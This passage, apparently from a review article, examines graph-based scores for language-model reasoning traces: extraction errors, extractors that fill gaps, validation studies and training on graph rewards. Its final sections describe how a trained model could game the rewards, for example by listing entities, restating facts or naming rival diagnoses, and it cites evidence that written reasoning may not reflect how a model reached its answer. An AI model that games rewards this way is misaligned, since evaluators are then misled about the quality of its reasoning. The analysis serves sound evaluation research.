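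This understates the error in the number of components. With an overcount of 47%, a graph with 11 components, as in Denver, would appear to have about 16. A score equal to one divided by the number of components, like the one in *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*, would fall by about a third. The share of nodes in the largest component is off by only 2% in the same graphs, so an evaluator who has to use automatic extraction should prefer that measure to the number of components.

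Estimating these effects by adding artificial errors to a correct graph would be convenient, because nobody would have to label real extractions. The researchers tried four ways of adding errors, matching the precision and recall of the real extractors. The table compares the results in the least accurate group.

| Source of the errors | Components | Share in the largest component | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
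| Real extraction | +270% | −17% | −35% |
| Random links between existing nodes | +4% | +8% | +25% |
| Random links that favour well-connected nodes | +419% | −7% | +18% |
| Links to invented nodes | +504% | −20% | −63% |
| Links to misspelt copies of nodes | +1,539% | −42% | −66% |

Real extraction errors make the graph sparser because they add nodes, whereas simulated errors that randomly link existing nodes make it denser. The simulations with new nodes get the direction right but exaggerate the effect. Cai and O'Connor say the exaggeration is more than fourfold for every measure, though their own figures show less for several. Each simulation used only one kind of incorrect link, while real extractors make several kinds of error at once.

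These results come from membership lists and older models, so they could overstate or understate the effect of extraction errors on reasoning traces. Reasoning traces need no text recognition, and current models make fewer mistakes. But an error is more likely to disconnect the graph of a trace. People in the registers belonged to between two and four clubs on average, so a member with one misspelt club usually stays connected through another. The complete refrigerator graph has six triplets for seven nodes, the minimum needed to connect them, so losing any one splits the graph.

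### Low error rates and missing facts

Some newer studies report much lower error rates. Shi and colleagues built a system that searches the web and writes long reports. It stores what it has found as triplets and looks for weak or missing links to decide what to search for next. They examined all 6,014 triplets from the first round of 100 research tasks and found problems in 2.4% of them:

- 1.48% were related to the evidence but not directly stated in it;
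- 0.65% had no basis in the evidence;
- 0.27% had a distorted direction or meaning.

This audit measures precision, so it covers only the triplets that the extractor returned, not the facts it left out. An extractor that returned only T1 and T2 from the complete refrigerator trace would have an error rate of zero, even though it had missed the vaccine, its temperature limit and the conclusion. The 2.4% therefore can't replace the 5% in the chain calculation, because that calculation concerns missing triplets. Omissions may well be the bigger problem. In the tests by Mo and colleagues described earlier, the best of three systems preserved only about two thirds of the facts in an article.

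The most common problem in the audit, triplets that are plausible but unstated, is also the most worrying for tests of reasoning. T6 would be such a triplet if an extractor added it to the original trace. Shi and colleagues consider these triplets partly useful, because they can prompt a search that later confirms them. This makes sense for a system that gathers information, but it prevents an evaluator from using the extracted triplets to tell whether the model stated the link.

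Errors are also hard to count automatically. In *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports*, Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026) extracted triplets from the annual reports of Volvo and the medical technology company Elekta. They had no correct triplets to compare these with, so they checked whether each triplet's subject and object appeared in the source passage.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the extractor and a hand-made list of relations, exact matching failed to find 65.2% of the subjects and 22.5% of the objects in the Volvo report. After a language-model judge re-examined the failures, the rates fell to 1.6% for subjects and 0.24% for objects. Most of the names that had seemed invented were correct, and the extractor had used them to replace a pronoun or fill in an unstated subject. For example, a good extractor should turn "It warmed to 14 °C" into a triplet about the refrigerator,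 but an exact-match check would penalise it for doing so.

There is reason for some caution about the low final figures. The researchers reviewed only ten of the judge's decisions by hand. All ten were right, but that is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 25%. The check also has the same weakness as the one by Sternfeld and colleagues, because it covers names and not claims. Like Shi and colleagues, the researchers did not measure how many facts the extractor missed, so, as they acknowledge, a cautious extractor could look good.

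Unsupported subjects remained more common than unsupported objects. Wesslund and colleagues suggest that this happens because financial reports often leave out who did something, so the extractor has to guess, while amounts and dates are easy to copy. Reasoning traces leave out subjects too. If a model wrote "Stored overnight at 14 °C", the extractor would have to choose batch 7, the vaccine or something else in the refrigerator as the subject, and that choice would determine which parts of the graph are connected.

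### Extractors that repair the text

Some extraction methods deliberately add links that are missing from the text. In MedCEG, Mu and colleagues use a prompt with this rule for gaps in the reasoning: "Add missing, but clinically essential, procedural steps that connect key events." In their example, a text goes from a mass to a diagnosis without mentioning a test, so the extractor must add the triplets (patient, undergoes, biopsy) and (biopsy, was performed on, mass).

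If an extractor follows this rule, the graph hides the gap it was supposed to reveal. If a doctor made the serious mistake of diagnosing cancer from a lump without ordering a biopsy, the graph would show a biopsy anyway. In the refrigerator example, adding T5 and T6 to the original trace would raise its combined MedCEG score from 0.77 to 1.00, even though the model's text would be the same.

The likely defence of the rule is that the prompt builds reference graphs, and the rule is reasonable for that purpose. A reference graph should contain every step needed for a sound argument, including steps left implicit in the written explanation. If the reference includes the biopsy, a trace that omits it loses points. The added step might never have happened, but a triplet enters the reference only if at least two of three models produce it.

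This defence fails if the same prompt also extracts triplets from the traces that the system scores. Mu and colleagues say they extract those triplets with GPT-OSS-120B, one of the three models that build the reference graphs. They refer back to their description of that process, which suggests that the prompt is the same, but they don't say so. If it is, the extractor may add the biopsy to both graphs, and the trace gets credit for a step that it doesn't contain. The two-of-three rule doesn't prevent this, because only one model extracts triplets from the trace.

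Zheng and colleagues also favour connected graphs in MedPRMBench, their test set for programs that check medical reasoning. Their extraction procedure "encourages connected evidence paths", and three later steps reinforce this:

- The program adds a "bridge" between nodes with similar names.
- It keeps only the nodes that it can reach from the conclusion.
- If a language model judges that the graph is not sufficient for the correct answer, the program adds more triplets, but only ones that connect to the existing graph.

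The finished graph is therefore connected by design, however disjointed the original explanation was.

In the paper's worked example, the bridge is harmless. One model had written "humeral head forced posteriorly" and another "humeral head is forced posteriorly", so the bridge connects two nodes that should have been one. The researchers recognise that a threshold low enough to catch all such cases would also create false connections.

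The defence that the graphs are only references is stronger for the work of Zheng and colleagues, who use the graphs to write correct solutions and to choose where to insert errors. The models being tested then read the solutions as prose. A repaired graph can make a test item slightly unnatural, but it doesn't hide gaps in a model's reasoning.

Evaluators could keep the benefits of repair by marking every triplet the extractor adds and calculating each score with and without the added triplets. The original refrigerator trace would have three components without them and one with them. The difference would show how much of the argument the reader has to supply.

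### Safeguards

One safeguard is to store the source of each triplet, ideally the exact words. Shi and colleagues give every link references to its supporting evidence, which makes an audit much easier. Gong and colleagues keep the passage behind each triplet and give it to the model that answers the question, partly because triplets leave out details. But to catch an invented T6, a check must confirm that the quoted words support the relation, not just that they contain the names. It also has to allow for changes in wording, as the results from the Volvo report show. Checking sources can't reveal facts that the extractor missed.

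Using several extractors can remove errors that only one of them makes, although the improvement was modest in the tests by Tiwari and colleagues. Cai and O'Connor's results suggest that averaging the component counts from several extractors would barely reduce the bias, because nearly all the errors in their most accurate group were overcounts. The average error in that group's component counts was 46.9% ignoring direction, and 46.7% when overcounts and undercounts could cancel out.

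Repeat runs have a similar weakness, because they measure stability, not accuracy. When the smallest Llama model processed four transcriptions of the Rhodesia register, its node counts were between 78.6% and 122.7% too high. The spread is a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't show that all four graphs were far too large.

Mu and colleagues had a model rewrite 1,000 medical explanations, extracted new graphs from the rewritten texts, and measured their overlap with the original graphs (the shared part divided by everything in either graph). The average overlap was 0.71 when the model saw only the explanation and 0.92 when it also saw the original graph. They conclude that rewriting without the graph loses information. Because both the text and the extraction could change, these results are only indirect evidence of how much two extractions of the same text would differ.

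A human audit can find both invented and missing triplets, provided that the auditor reads the text and doesn't just check the extractor's output. It is probably best for the auditor to list the facts before seeing any triplets, because a fluent list can make the text seem fully covered. Auditors also disagree with each other. Two physicians who independently labelled the faulty steps in a subset of MedPRMBench agreed on 84.7% of steps, with a Cohen's κ of 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

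There is some evidence that such reviews are worth the effort. Zheng and colleagues trained one error-checking program on data that physicians had reviewed and another on unreviewed data. The program trained on reviewed data caught more of the faulty steps, by 6.55 percentage points, and its rate of false alarms on correct solutions was 2.1% rather than 5.6%. The physicians reviewed labels for reasoning steps, but an extractor's output could benefit from the same treatment.

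The most direct test of whether an extractor fills gaps starts with traces that state every link. An evaluator deletes the sentence that states one link, such as the one that places batch 7 in the refrigerator, and runs the extractor on both versions. If the link still appears in the graph from the edited version, the extractor added it. None of the studies in this section tests a triplet extractor this way.

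The closest is MedPRMBench, which includes solutions with a deleted prerequisite. Zheng and colleagues trained a program specifically for the benchmark, but it still missed nearly half of the prerequisite errors. Including examples of these errors in its training data raised the share it caught by only 7.4 percentage points. The program reads prose and doesn't build a graph, so the result isn't direct evidence about extractors, but it suggests that language models have trouble noticing missing steps.

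A planted-gap test measures how often the extractor preserves a real gap and how often it breaks a complete argument. Interpreting a broken graph requires both rates. Suppose 20 of 100 traces have a real gap, and the extractor preserves the gap in 16 of them. Suppose it also breaks 34% of the other 80 traces, which is the rate for eight-triplet chains when it recovers each triplet with probability 0.95. That adds about 27 broken graphs, so only 16 of the 43 broken graphs, or 37%, would come from traces with a real gap.

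## Whether graph scores agree with other signs of good reasoning

Even with perfect extraction, a graph score is useful only if it agrees with some independent sign of good reasoning. Researchers can check it against expert judgement, correct answers, planted errors or the effect of removing a step. These checks test different things, so a score can pass one and fail another.

### Standards of comparison

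Experts can judge directly whether a conclusion follows. A pharmacist who read the refrigerator trace might well notice that nothing in it shows that batch 7 was in the refrigerator. But experts are slow and disagree with each other, and their verdicts depend on their instructions, as in the human check by Nguyen and colleagues.

Accuracy is much easier to check, but it can't distinguish the original refrigerator trace from a repaired one that includes T5 and T6, because both give the same answer. A score can also predict accuracy for reasons unrelated to the quality of the argument. Models tend to write more on hard questions, so a score that depends on length may only reflect how hard the question is.

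Researchers can test a score by planting errors in a trace, because they then know exactly what is wrong. If they change 14 °C to 4 °C and leave the conclusion alone, a score that measures whether the conclusion follows should fall. A drop would show only that the score responds to that kind of error, and the errors that models make by themselves may be harder to detect.

Removing a step and letting the model continue tests whether the model relied on it, which is evidence about faithfulness, not logic.

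In the studies below, each node is a whole statement or a group of similar statements, not a single entity. The studies' results are therefore at best indirect evidence about triplet graphs.

### Graph features and correct answers

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, built statement graphs from the traces of three open models. A language model grouped neighbouring paragraphs into steps, then labelled each pair of steps as supporting, contradictory or independent. The researchers repeated the labelling until the results were stable and calculated three main measures:

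- exploration density, the number of arrows divided by the number possible, |E| / (|V|(|V| − 1));
- branching ratio, the share of steps with more than one outgoing arrow;
- convergence ratio, the share of steps with more than one incoming arrow.

The statement graph of the refrigerator example has four steps and three arrows, two of which lead to the conclusion. Its density is 3/12, its branching ratio is 0 and its convergence ratio is 1/4. These three values would stay the same if the log recorded 4 °C.

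The models answered graduate-level science questions with no worked examples in the prompt, with concise examples, or with long ones. Accuracy correlated with density (0.68), branching (0.67) and convergence (0.68). Xiong and colleagues call these strong associations, but they seem to rest on only nine data points, each the average for one model with one type of prompt. Recalculating the density correlation from those published averages gives the same 0.68. Even if the nine points were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.68 would run from about 0.03 to 0.93.

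In the same averages, the number of steps per trace has a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, higher than any of the graph measures. The averages also can't show whether traces with denser graphs are more often right for a given model and prompt. Adding examples to the prompt made the graphs simpler and the answers worse, and it could have done both without one causing the other.

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* has a better design, because it makes a prediction for each trace. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues also use steps as nodes. Llama 3.1 8B labels the links between steps as inference, background, observation, reflection or repetition, and rates each link's strength from 0 to 10. A program merges repeated steps. A graph neural network then predicts whether the final answer is correct without using the text.

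The researchers checked 95 of the link labels against the majority vote of three annotators, one of which was a language model. The labels matched the vote 85.3% of the time.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the network correctly predicted correctness for 70.5%, 65.4% and 64.8% of the traces from three models. Using trace length alone, the figures were 65.9%, 57.6% and 61.4%, so the graph adds between 3.4 and 7.8 percentage points. The next table shows the results for the first model when the researchers changed the information available to the predictor.

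| Information used | Correct predictions, % |
|---|---|
| Summaries of graph size, density and arrows per step | 60.5 |
| Trace length only | 65.9 |
| Features of the steps in order, without arrows | 66.1 |
| Graph without the types of link | 66.1 |
| Averages of step and link features | 68.4 |
| Full graph | 70.5 |
| Full graph and the text of the steps | 64.8 |

The summaries in the first row, which are the closest to the measures Xiong and colleagues used, predicted correctness less well than length did. Averaging the features, which discards the pattern of connections, lowered performance by 2.1 points, less than the typical variation between test splits.

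Banfi and colleagues interpret the success of the full graph as a sign that the shape of the reasoning carries information about its quality. That may be partly true, but the link labels came from a language model that had read the text. If the model was less likely to write "inference" or give a high strength where a step looked wrong, the labels would have passed some of its judgement about the content to the predictor. The text itself may have failed to help because the training set had fewer than 450 traces.

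The graphs were nearly useless for finding errors inside a step. A second network recognised 65.2% of relevant steps and 66.5% of redundant ones, but only 7.9% of the steps that a language-model judge had marked wrong and 7.0% of those marked partly wrong. The researchers conclude that redundancy depends on how a step relates to other steps, whereas this kind of error depends on what the step states. A wrong temperature in the refrigerator trace would be one example.

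Wrong steps came before one of their prerequisites about 7% more often than correct steps did, which is relevant to premise 4, that each step has its prerequisites. But every arrow initially runs from an earlier step to a later one, so a step can seem to precede its own prerequisite only when merging repeated steps creates a loop. The result may therefore mean that models repeat themselves more around their mistakes.

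The two studies also report different results for converging arrows. Xiong and colleagues associate more convergence with higher accuracy. Banfi and colleagues found that wrong answers were associated with steps in the middle of the trace that combined many earlier threads. They also found that the most informative steps in successful traces were in the first quarter and mostly involved planning. Both studies could be right, since a step with two incoming arrows counts as convergent whether or not it is overloaded. Still, it is too early to reward a trace for having more converging arrows.

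Graph predictions can be useful without explaining why an argument is good. Banfi and colleagues had a model answer each question from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, five times, and picked the trace that the network rated most likely to be correct. The chosen trace was right 54.5% of the time, compared with 43.2% for an average trace and 51.6% for the best method that did not use graphs. Combining the network with a measure of the model's uncertainty raised the figure to 56.1%. The test set was 30% of the 600 questions, so the network's lead of 2.9 points over the best method without graphs amounts to about five questions. The network had also trained on the same model's answers to questions from the same benchmark, while the competing reward models were general-purpose.

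### Similarity to expert solutions

In *The Shape of Reasoning*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that graph measures are too simple to describe good reasoning. They collected traces from eight models on 180 problems from the AIME mathematics competition and compared each trace with a solution written by a member of an online mathematics community.

To do this, they turned each step into an embedding and aligned the two sequences with an algorithm from biology that allows for gaps. The score is the average cosine similarity of the matched steps. Because it measures resemblance to an expert's text, a valid but unusual proof could score badly. As with S3KG, a trace with one wrong number could still score well.

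The researchers then tried to predict this score from two sets of features. The *topological* features describe how the embedded steps are spread out. To compute them, a program links every two steps that are less than a certain distance apart, then gradually increases that distance. At first each step is its own component, and the components merge as the distance grows until one remains. The program records the distances at which components merge and at which loops appear and fill in. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (2025) proposes the same technique for finding "logical leaps and semantic breaks".

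The graph features include loops, path lengths and how tightly the nodes cluster. Each node is a group of steps with similar embeddings, and the arrows show the order in which the trace visits the groups, not logical dependence between them.

On average, the topological features explained 23.6% of the variation in the alignment score and the graph features explained 6.4%. Much of this gap arises because there were about 25 usable topological features and only six graph features. With 180 traces per model, 25 random features would explain about 14% of the variation and six would explain about 3%. After the standard adjustment for the number of features, the figures are 11.2% and 3.2%. The topological features still did better for seven of the eight models.

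The graph features also had a disadvantage. The program makes up to 200 groups, and for a trace with 200 steps or fewer, it makes as many groups as steps. Unless some steps are identical, the graph is then a chain with no loops or clusters, however tangled the reasoning was. The refrigerator trace, for example, would be four nodes in a row.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limitation that both the alignment score and the topological features come from the same embeddings. A different embedding model could create or remove loops without changing the argument. Their results are reasonable evidence that the spread of the steps predicts similarity to an expert's solution better than these graph features do. They don't show that topology captures logical structure, or that it would outperform a graph of real dependencies.

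### Agreement between traces and removal of the central one

*GRAPHEVAL* (Revalor, Quer and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's traces with each other instead of scoring them one at a time. (It is unrelated to the 2024 GraphEval.) The model answers the same question 20 times and states which earlier steps each step depends on. GPT-4o then splits the steps into facts with a subject, a verb and an object. These facts look like triplets, but each whole fact is one node, so the result is a statement graph.

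The distance between two graphs is

d = 1 − [β · S_conc + (1 − β) · exp(−γ · nGED²)],

where S_conc is the similarity of the concluding facts, and nGED is the cost of turning one graph into the other, relative to their size. The weights are β = 0.4 and γ = 5. The coherence score is 1 / (1 + the average distance), and uncertainty is 1 minus that.

To test the coherence score, the researchers altered the sets of traces. When they replaced all the traces with ones from unrelated questions, coherence fell from 0.42–0.69 to 0.34–0.41. When they replaced them with near-copies of one trace, it rose to about 0.9, whether or not that trace was good. So, as with FactSelfCheck, an unsupported assumption that all the traces share would improve the score.

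They also compared uncertainty with faithfulness. Their main test of faithfulness gives the model more and more of a trace and checks whether it reaches the answer before the end. If it does, the remaining steps were probably unnecessary. Greater uncertainty went with lower faithfulness in 16 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, but most of the correlations were weak. The median was −0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The strongest, −0.54, was for DeepSeek R1 on AIME.

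The graphs may also have contributed little. The correlation changed by at most 0.085 when the researchers varied β from 0 to 1, even though at β = 1 the distance depends only on the graph's concluding facts.

The most relevant evidence for premise 5 comes from Revalor and colleagues' audit of whole arguments. They picked the *central* trace, the one whose graph is most similar to the others and whose facts recur most often in them, and compared its answer with a majority vote. They examined the questions that only one method answered correctly. An argument counted as sound if its starting facts were true, each later fact followed from its stated premises, and the argument as a whole entailed the answer. A human annotator and a language model applied this standard and agreed closely (κ = 0.91).

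On average, 71.8% of the central trace's wins were sound, compared with 46.9% of the majority vote's. This suggests that agreement about the reasoning can identify better arguments than agreement about the answer can. The comparison is uneven, though, because a win for the central trace counts as sound if its one argument is sound, while a win for the majority counts only if most of the supporting traces are sound. It is also unclear how the average treats at least two of the 18 combinations, in which the majority vote had no wins. Choosing the central trace reduced the smallest model's accuracy by 7.6 points on school arithmetic and 9.0 on medical questions, but raised DeepSeek R1's accuracy on five of six datasets.

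Finally, the researchers showed the model the central trace, prohibited it from using any of the trace's steps, and collected 20 alternatives. On average, accuracy stayed the same but faithfulness fell in 30.6% of cases. The highest figure was 55%, for Phi-4 on questions that need everyday knowledge. Revalor and colleagues conclude that the central trace is often essential for faithful reasoning.

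The experiment lacks a control needed to support this conclusion. Prohibiting any good argument might push a model towards a worse one, so the researchers would also have to prohibit a less central trace and show that this does less damage. The reported percentages also leave out the cases where faithfulness rose. By chance alone, faithfulness would be expected to fall in some cases and rise in roughly as many. The prohibited trace also contains its own answer. If the model could still see the trace during the faithfulness test, it could give that answer early for reasons unrelated to the new reasoning.

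The graphs' dependency arrows were often wrong. In a check of 1,500 graphs, a language-model judge accepted 68.8% to 77.0% of the arrows, depending on which model had split the steps into facts.

### The model's reasoning or only its text

Graph scores could match experts' judgments and predict correct answers even if the graph describes only what the model wrote. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) treat the graph as an "output artifact, not the model's hidden reasoning process", and test whether its parts are correct.

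Each node holds a sub-question, its answer and the supporting passages, so this too is a statement graph. An arrow means that one sub-question needs the answer to another. For the clinic, the sub-questions might be which refrigerator held batch 7, how warm that refrigerator got and what the vaccine's temperature limit is. Arrows would run from the first to the second, and from the second and third to the final question.

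The researchers used 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, which comes with correct graphs. They first gave models the steps and asked only for the arrows between them, then gave them the sub-questions and asked for the answers and arrows, and finally asked for the whole graph. The models in the table are now more than a year old.

| Model | Arrows, all steps given (F1) | Arrows, sub-questions given (F1) | Answers, sub-questions given (F1) | Correct links recovered in whole graph, % |
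|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.797 | 0.803 | 0.386 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.899 | 0.909 | 0.625 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.419 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.986 | 0.981 | 0.468 | 80.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.697 | 89.0 |

GPT-5 drew almost all the arrows correctly, but its intermediate answers had lower F1 scores than those of Llama 3.1 70B, which made many more mistakes with the arrows. F1 here measures shared words, so differences in wording may explain some of the low scores. Even so, an evaluator who looked only at the structure would rank the two models in the wrong order for the accuracy of their steps.

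Liu, Fu and Wu also tested whether a correct graph helps to predict which answers are right. They sampled each sub-answer repeatedly, conditional on the answers it depended on, and combined the frequencies:

p(A_f = y) = Σ Π p(aᵢ | a_pa(i)),

where A_f is the final answer, aᵢ is the answer at node i, a_pa(i) stands for the answers at the nodes that lead to it, and the sum covers every combination of intermediate answers. Suppose the model reads the temperature as 14 °C in eight samples and 5 °C in two, and always reads the limit as 8 °C. If it concludes "spoiled" from 14 °C and "usable" from 5 °C every time, its confidence in "spoiled" is 0.8.

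With this method, a correct answer had a 79.5% chance of receiving higher confidence than a wrong one. Sampling ordinary traces and counting how often they agreed gave 76.6%, and adding the graph to the prompt gave 76.4%. The graph therefore helped slightly when used to calculate confidence, but not when added to the prompt. The gain did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-32B.

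The calculation also depends on having the right arrows. For 446 questions, Llama 3.1 70B drew a graph with no loops in which every step led to the final question, but at least one arrow was wrong or missing. All 446 graphs would get full marks for reachability, but using their arrows instead of the correct ones lowered the F1 of the final answers from 0.657 to 0.599.

Researchers have to intervene in the reasoning to find out whether the text shows which steps mattered to the model. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues stop a reasoning trace before and after a given step and let the model finish it 50 times from each point. They define the step's importance as the change in how often the model reaches its original answer. They call a step *consequential* if they are at least 95% confident that the change exceeds 10 percentage points.

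In one geometry solution, the model wrote two similar sentences about a possible error. The first, about the problem setup, changed nothing, but the second, about the position of a point, raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. A graph that labelled both sentences "reflection" would not distinguish them.

The main test used mathematics solutions from a small Qwen model, in which only about 2% of the steps were consequential. The researchers trained language models to find these steps from the text. In solutions with a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of the steps that the trained models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the maximum that measurement noise allowed. In solutions with a correct answer, only 8% to 16% were, when the maximum was about 72%. Models without this training did much worse.

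Du and colleagues tested readers of text, not graphs. But a language model drew the arrows in most of the statement graphs above by reading the text, so those graphs probably have a similar limitation. An evaluator might correctly see that a conclusion depends on a step without knowing whether writing that step affected the model's answer.

A step can also be logically necessary yet have no measured importance. If the model would look up the vaccine's temperature limit in every continuation, writing "The vaccine spoils above 8 °C" doesn't change the chance of its final answer, but the argument fails without that statement. Low measured importance is therefore not a reason to delete an arrow from a graph of the argument.

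For the same reason, one of the paper's conclusions seems too strong. With the model's longer reasoning mode switched on, the share of responses likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. The researchers infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. But each continuation still included the rest of the reasoning, so this shows that the model reliably reached the answer, not that it could have done so without the steps.

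Their test with hints is more direct evidence of a gap between a model's written reasoning and its computation. They gave a model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a suggested verdict in the prompt. The share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the suggestion to 15% with it, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. When given the suggestion, the model still wrote out its reasoning, but in most cases no single step made a measurable difference to the verdict.

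## What happens when models are trained on graph scores

Researchers can also train a model on a graph score, so that it learns to write traces that score well. The model may then give more correct answers, write traces that readers rate more highly, or reason more soundly. These are separate effects, and most of the evidence is about whether answers become more correct.

### How a score becomes a reward

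In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a question, a program gives each response a number called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The three systems in this section all build on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each response with the others in its group. The standard version gives a response with reward r an *advantage* of

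A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

In MedCEG, Mu and colleagues calculate the reward as 0.6 for a correct answer, 0.1 for the right format, and up to 0.3 for the combined score from the section on connectivity. A correct answer is worth twice as much as a perfect graph, but when all the responses to a question are correct, the graph score determines what the model learns. Suppose all eight responses to the clinic's question are correct. Four contain the original refrigerator trace, which scores 0.77, and four contain the complete version, which scores 1.00. Their rewards are 0.93 and 1.00, and dividing by the standard deviation turns this small difference into advantages of −1 and +1. The advantages would be the same if half the responses were right and half were wrong.

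Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, use a simpler score for medical multiple-choice questions. They generate each question from a path through a medical knowledge graph, and reward the model for mentioning the entities on that path:

R_path = min(1.2 · |T(r) ∩ T(P)| / |T(P)| + 0.3 · 𝟙[|T(r) ∩ T(P)| ≥ 2], 1.5) × φ.

T(r) is the set of words in the trace, T(P) is the set of words in the path's entity names, and φ is a penalty for repetitive text. A right answer then adds 0.1, and a wrong one subtracts 1.

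In *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*, the model labels each step, for example as "known" or "reflection", and lists its parents. The reward combines the scores described earlier (for components, reachability and the share of steps that lead to the answer) with a format check and the share of the text that lies between the starting conditions and the answer. The format check requires, for example, that a "known" step have no parents.

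A score that works on ordinary traces may stop working once a model is trained to raise it. A trace that mentions the vaccine's temperature limit usually does so because the argument uses it, so mentions are a reasonable sign of good reasoning. But if training rewards mentions, the model can learn to mention the limit without using it. Raising a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage is called *reward hacking*.

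### Better answers

Mu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate reasoning that a larger model had written from the evidence graphs, then trained it on the graph reward. The table shows its average accuracy on three benchmarks similar to the training cases (in-distribution) and three others (out-of-distribution). The recalculated columns give the plain average of the three published scores.

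| Training | In-distribution, published | In-distribution, recalculated | Out-of-distribution, published | Out-of-distribution, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.97 | 40.97 | 53.45 | 53.45 |
| Supervised only | 56.38 | 53.31 | 62.47 | 62.47 |
| Supervised, then graph reward | 58.59 | 56.87 | 64.09 | 64.52 |

It is unclear why some of the published averages differ from the recalculated ones. The final model is more accurate than the one with supervised training alone, by 2.2 and 1.6 points on the published figures, or 3.6 and 2.1 on the recalculated ones. Supervised training produced about four fifths of the total improvement over the untrained model.

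The graph reward seems to have contributed to the rest. When Mu and colleagues rewarded only the outcome, accuracy rose only slightly above its level after the first stage. Removing chain completeness lowered accuracy by 1.97 points in-distribution and 1.31 out-of-distribution, more than removing either of the other two scores, which is surprising because it makes up only 6% of the total reward. The researchers take this as evidence that step-by-step coherence matters, but they don't report repeat runs, so differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

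Rewarding the full evidence graph worked less well than rewarding only the critical one. Mu and colleagues suggest that too much supervision may stifle exploration. Another possible reason is that the full graph contains facts that don't bear on the diagnosis, so the model earns credit for repeating them.

Kansal and Jha compared several rewards on an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3 8B, after supervised training.

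| Reward | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.86 |
| Path alignment only | 79.29 |
| Correct answer only | 79.46 |
| Correct answer, with a penalty for wrong ones | 79.54 |
| Path alignment and correct answer | 68.03 |
| Path alignment and correct answer, with the penalty | 82.20 |
| All four types of reward | 55.21 |

Adding path alignment to the best reward based on answers alone raised accuracy by 2.66 points, about a quarter of the total gain of 11.34 points. Path alignment raised accuracy by more than 8 points even when the reward did not check any answers. Mentioning the right entities may help a model find the answer. But three different rewards all gave about 79% accuracy, and much of the gain may therefore come from something these runs had in common.

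The results also vary in ways that are hard to explain. Path alignment and the ordinary reward for correct answers each worked well alone, but combining them made the model less accurate than it had been before reinforcement learning. When Kansal and Jha skipped supervised training, adding path alignment to the correct-answer reward lowered accuracy at all three training sizes tested.

Kansal and Jha's main result is for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on paths of one to three triplets and tested on longer ones. It beat a model with only supervised training by 7.5 points on paths of four triplets and 11.1 points on paths of five. They credit the path reward with teaching the model to combine facts. However, they don't report results for a 14-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, so the gain may have come mostly from reinforcement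 learning in general.

*Graph Reasoning Paradigm* includes that comparison. The next table gives accuracy on three sets of math problems, again for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The second row appears to show training with only the reward for correct answers. "Clipping" is a safeguard against reward hacking, explained below.

| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on labelled graphs | 81.60 | 75.00 | 40.00 |
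| Standard GRPO | 88.75 | 79.85 | 43.80 |
| Graph rewards with clipping | 91.20 | 82.50 | 46.67 |
| The same, without reachability | 87.45 | 79.30 | 40.15 |
| The same, without reachability or the share of steps that lead to the answer | 83.12 | 76.55 | 35.80 |
| Graph rewards without clipping | 84.15 | 76.20 | 32.50 |

The full set of graph rewards improved on standard GRPO by 2.5 to 2.9 points, though AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the gain there is less than one problem on average. The last three rows are all below standard GRPO. Without clipping, accuracy on AIME24 even fell below its level after supervised training. A graph reward can make answers worse if its parts are badly balanced.

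### How a model could game the rewards

The next table applies two of the rewards to the refrigerator example. The MedCEG reward uses T1 to T6 as the reference graph with exact matching, as in the section on connectivity. The path alignment reward uses the path from "power failure" through "refrigerator" and "batch 7" to "spoiled", with no repetition penalty.

| Trace | MedCEG reasoning score | Path alignment |
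|---|---|---|
| Original four sentences | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Original, with T5 and T6 added | 1.00 | 1.3 |
| The same, plus "Batch 7 has not spoiled" | 1.00 | 1.3 |
| A list of the seven entities | 0.50 | 1.5 |

Path alignment gives the highest score to the list, which contains no argument at all. The real traces score slightly less because "failed" doesn't match "failure". Adding the facts that close the gap in the argument earns nothing, because the original trace already mentions "batch 7" and "refrigerator". (A summary of the algorithm in the paper refers to verifying triplets, but the formula only counts words.)

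A model can exploit this without seeing the reference path. The question was written from the path, so it and its answer options probably name several of the entities. A trace that repeats the question and comments on every option would mention many of them.

MedCEG is harder to game with a list of names, which gets half marks at most, and only if the extractor turns the names into nodes. Restating facts works better, because much of a reference graph is likely to come from the case description, so a model can reproduce many of its triplets by summarising the patient's history. None of the three MedCEG scores falls when a trace adds something false, so the contradictory trace in the table keeps its full score. A model could mention several rival diagnoses with their usual symptoms and get credit for whichever one is in the reference graph. The extractor may also fill gaps itself, as the previous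 sections explained, which would give the model less reason to write the missing steps.

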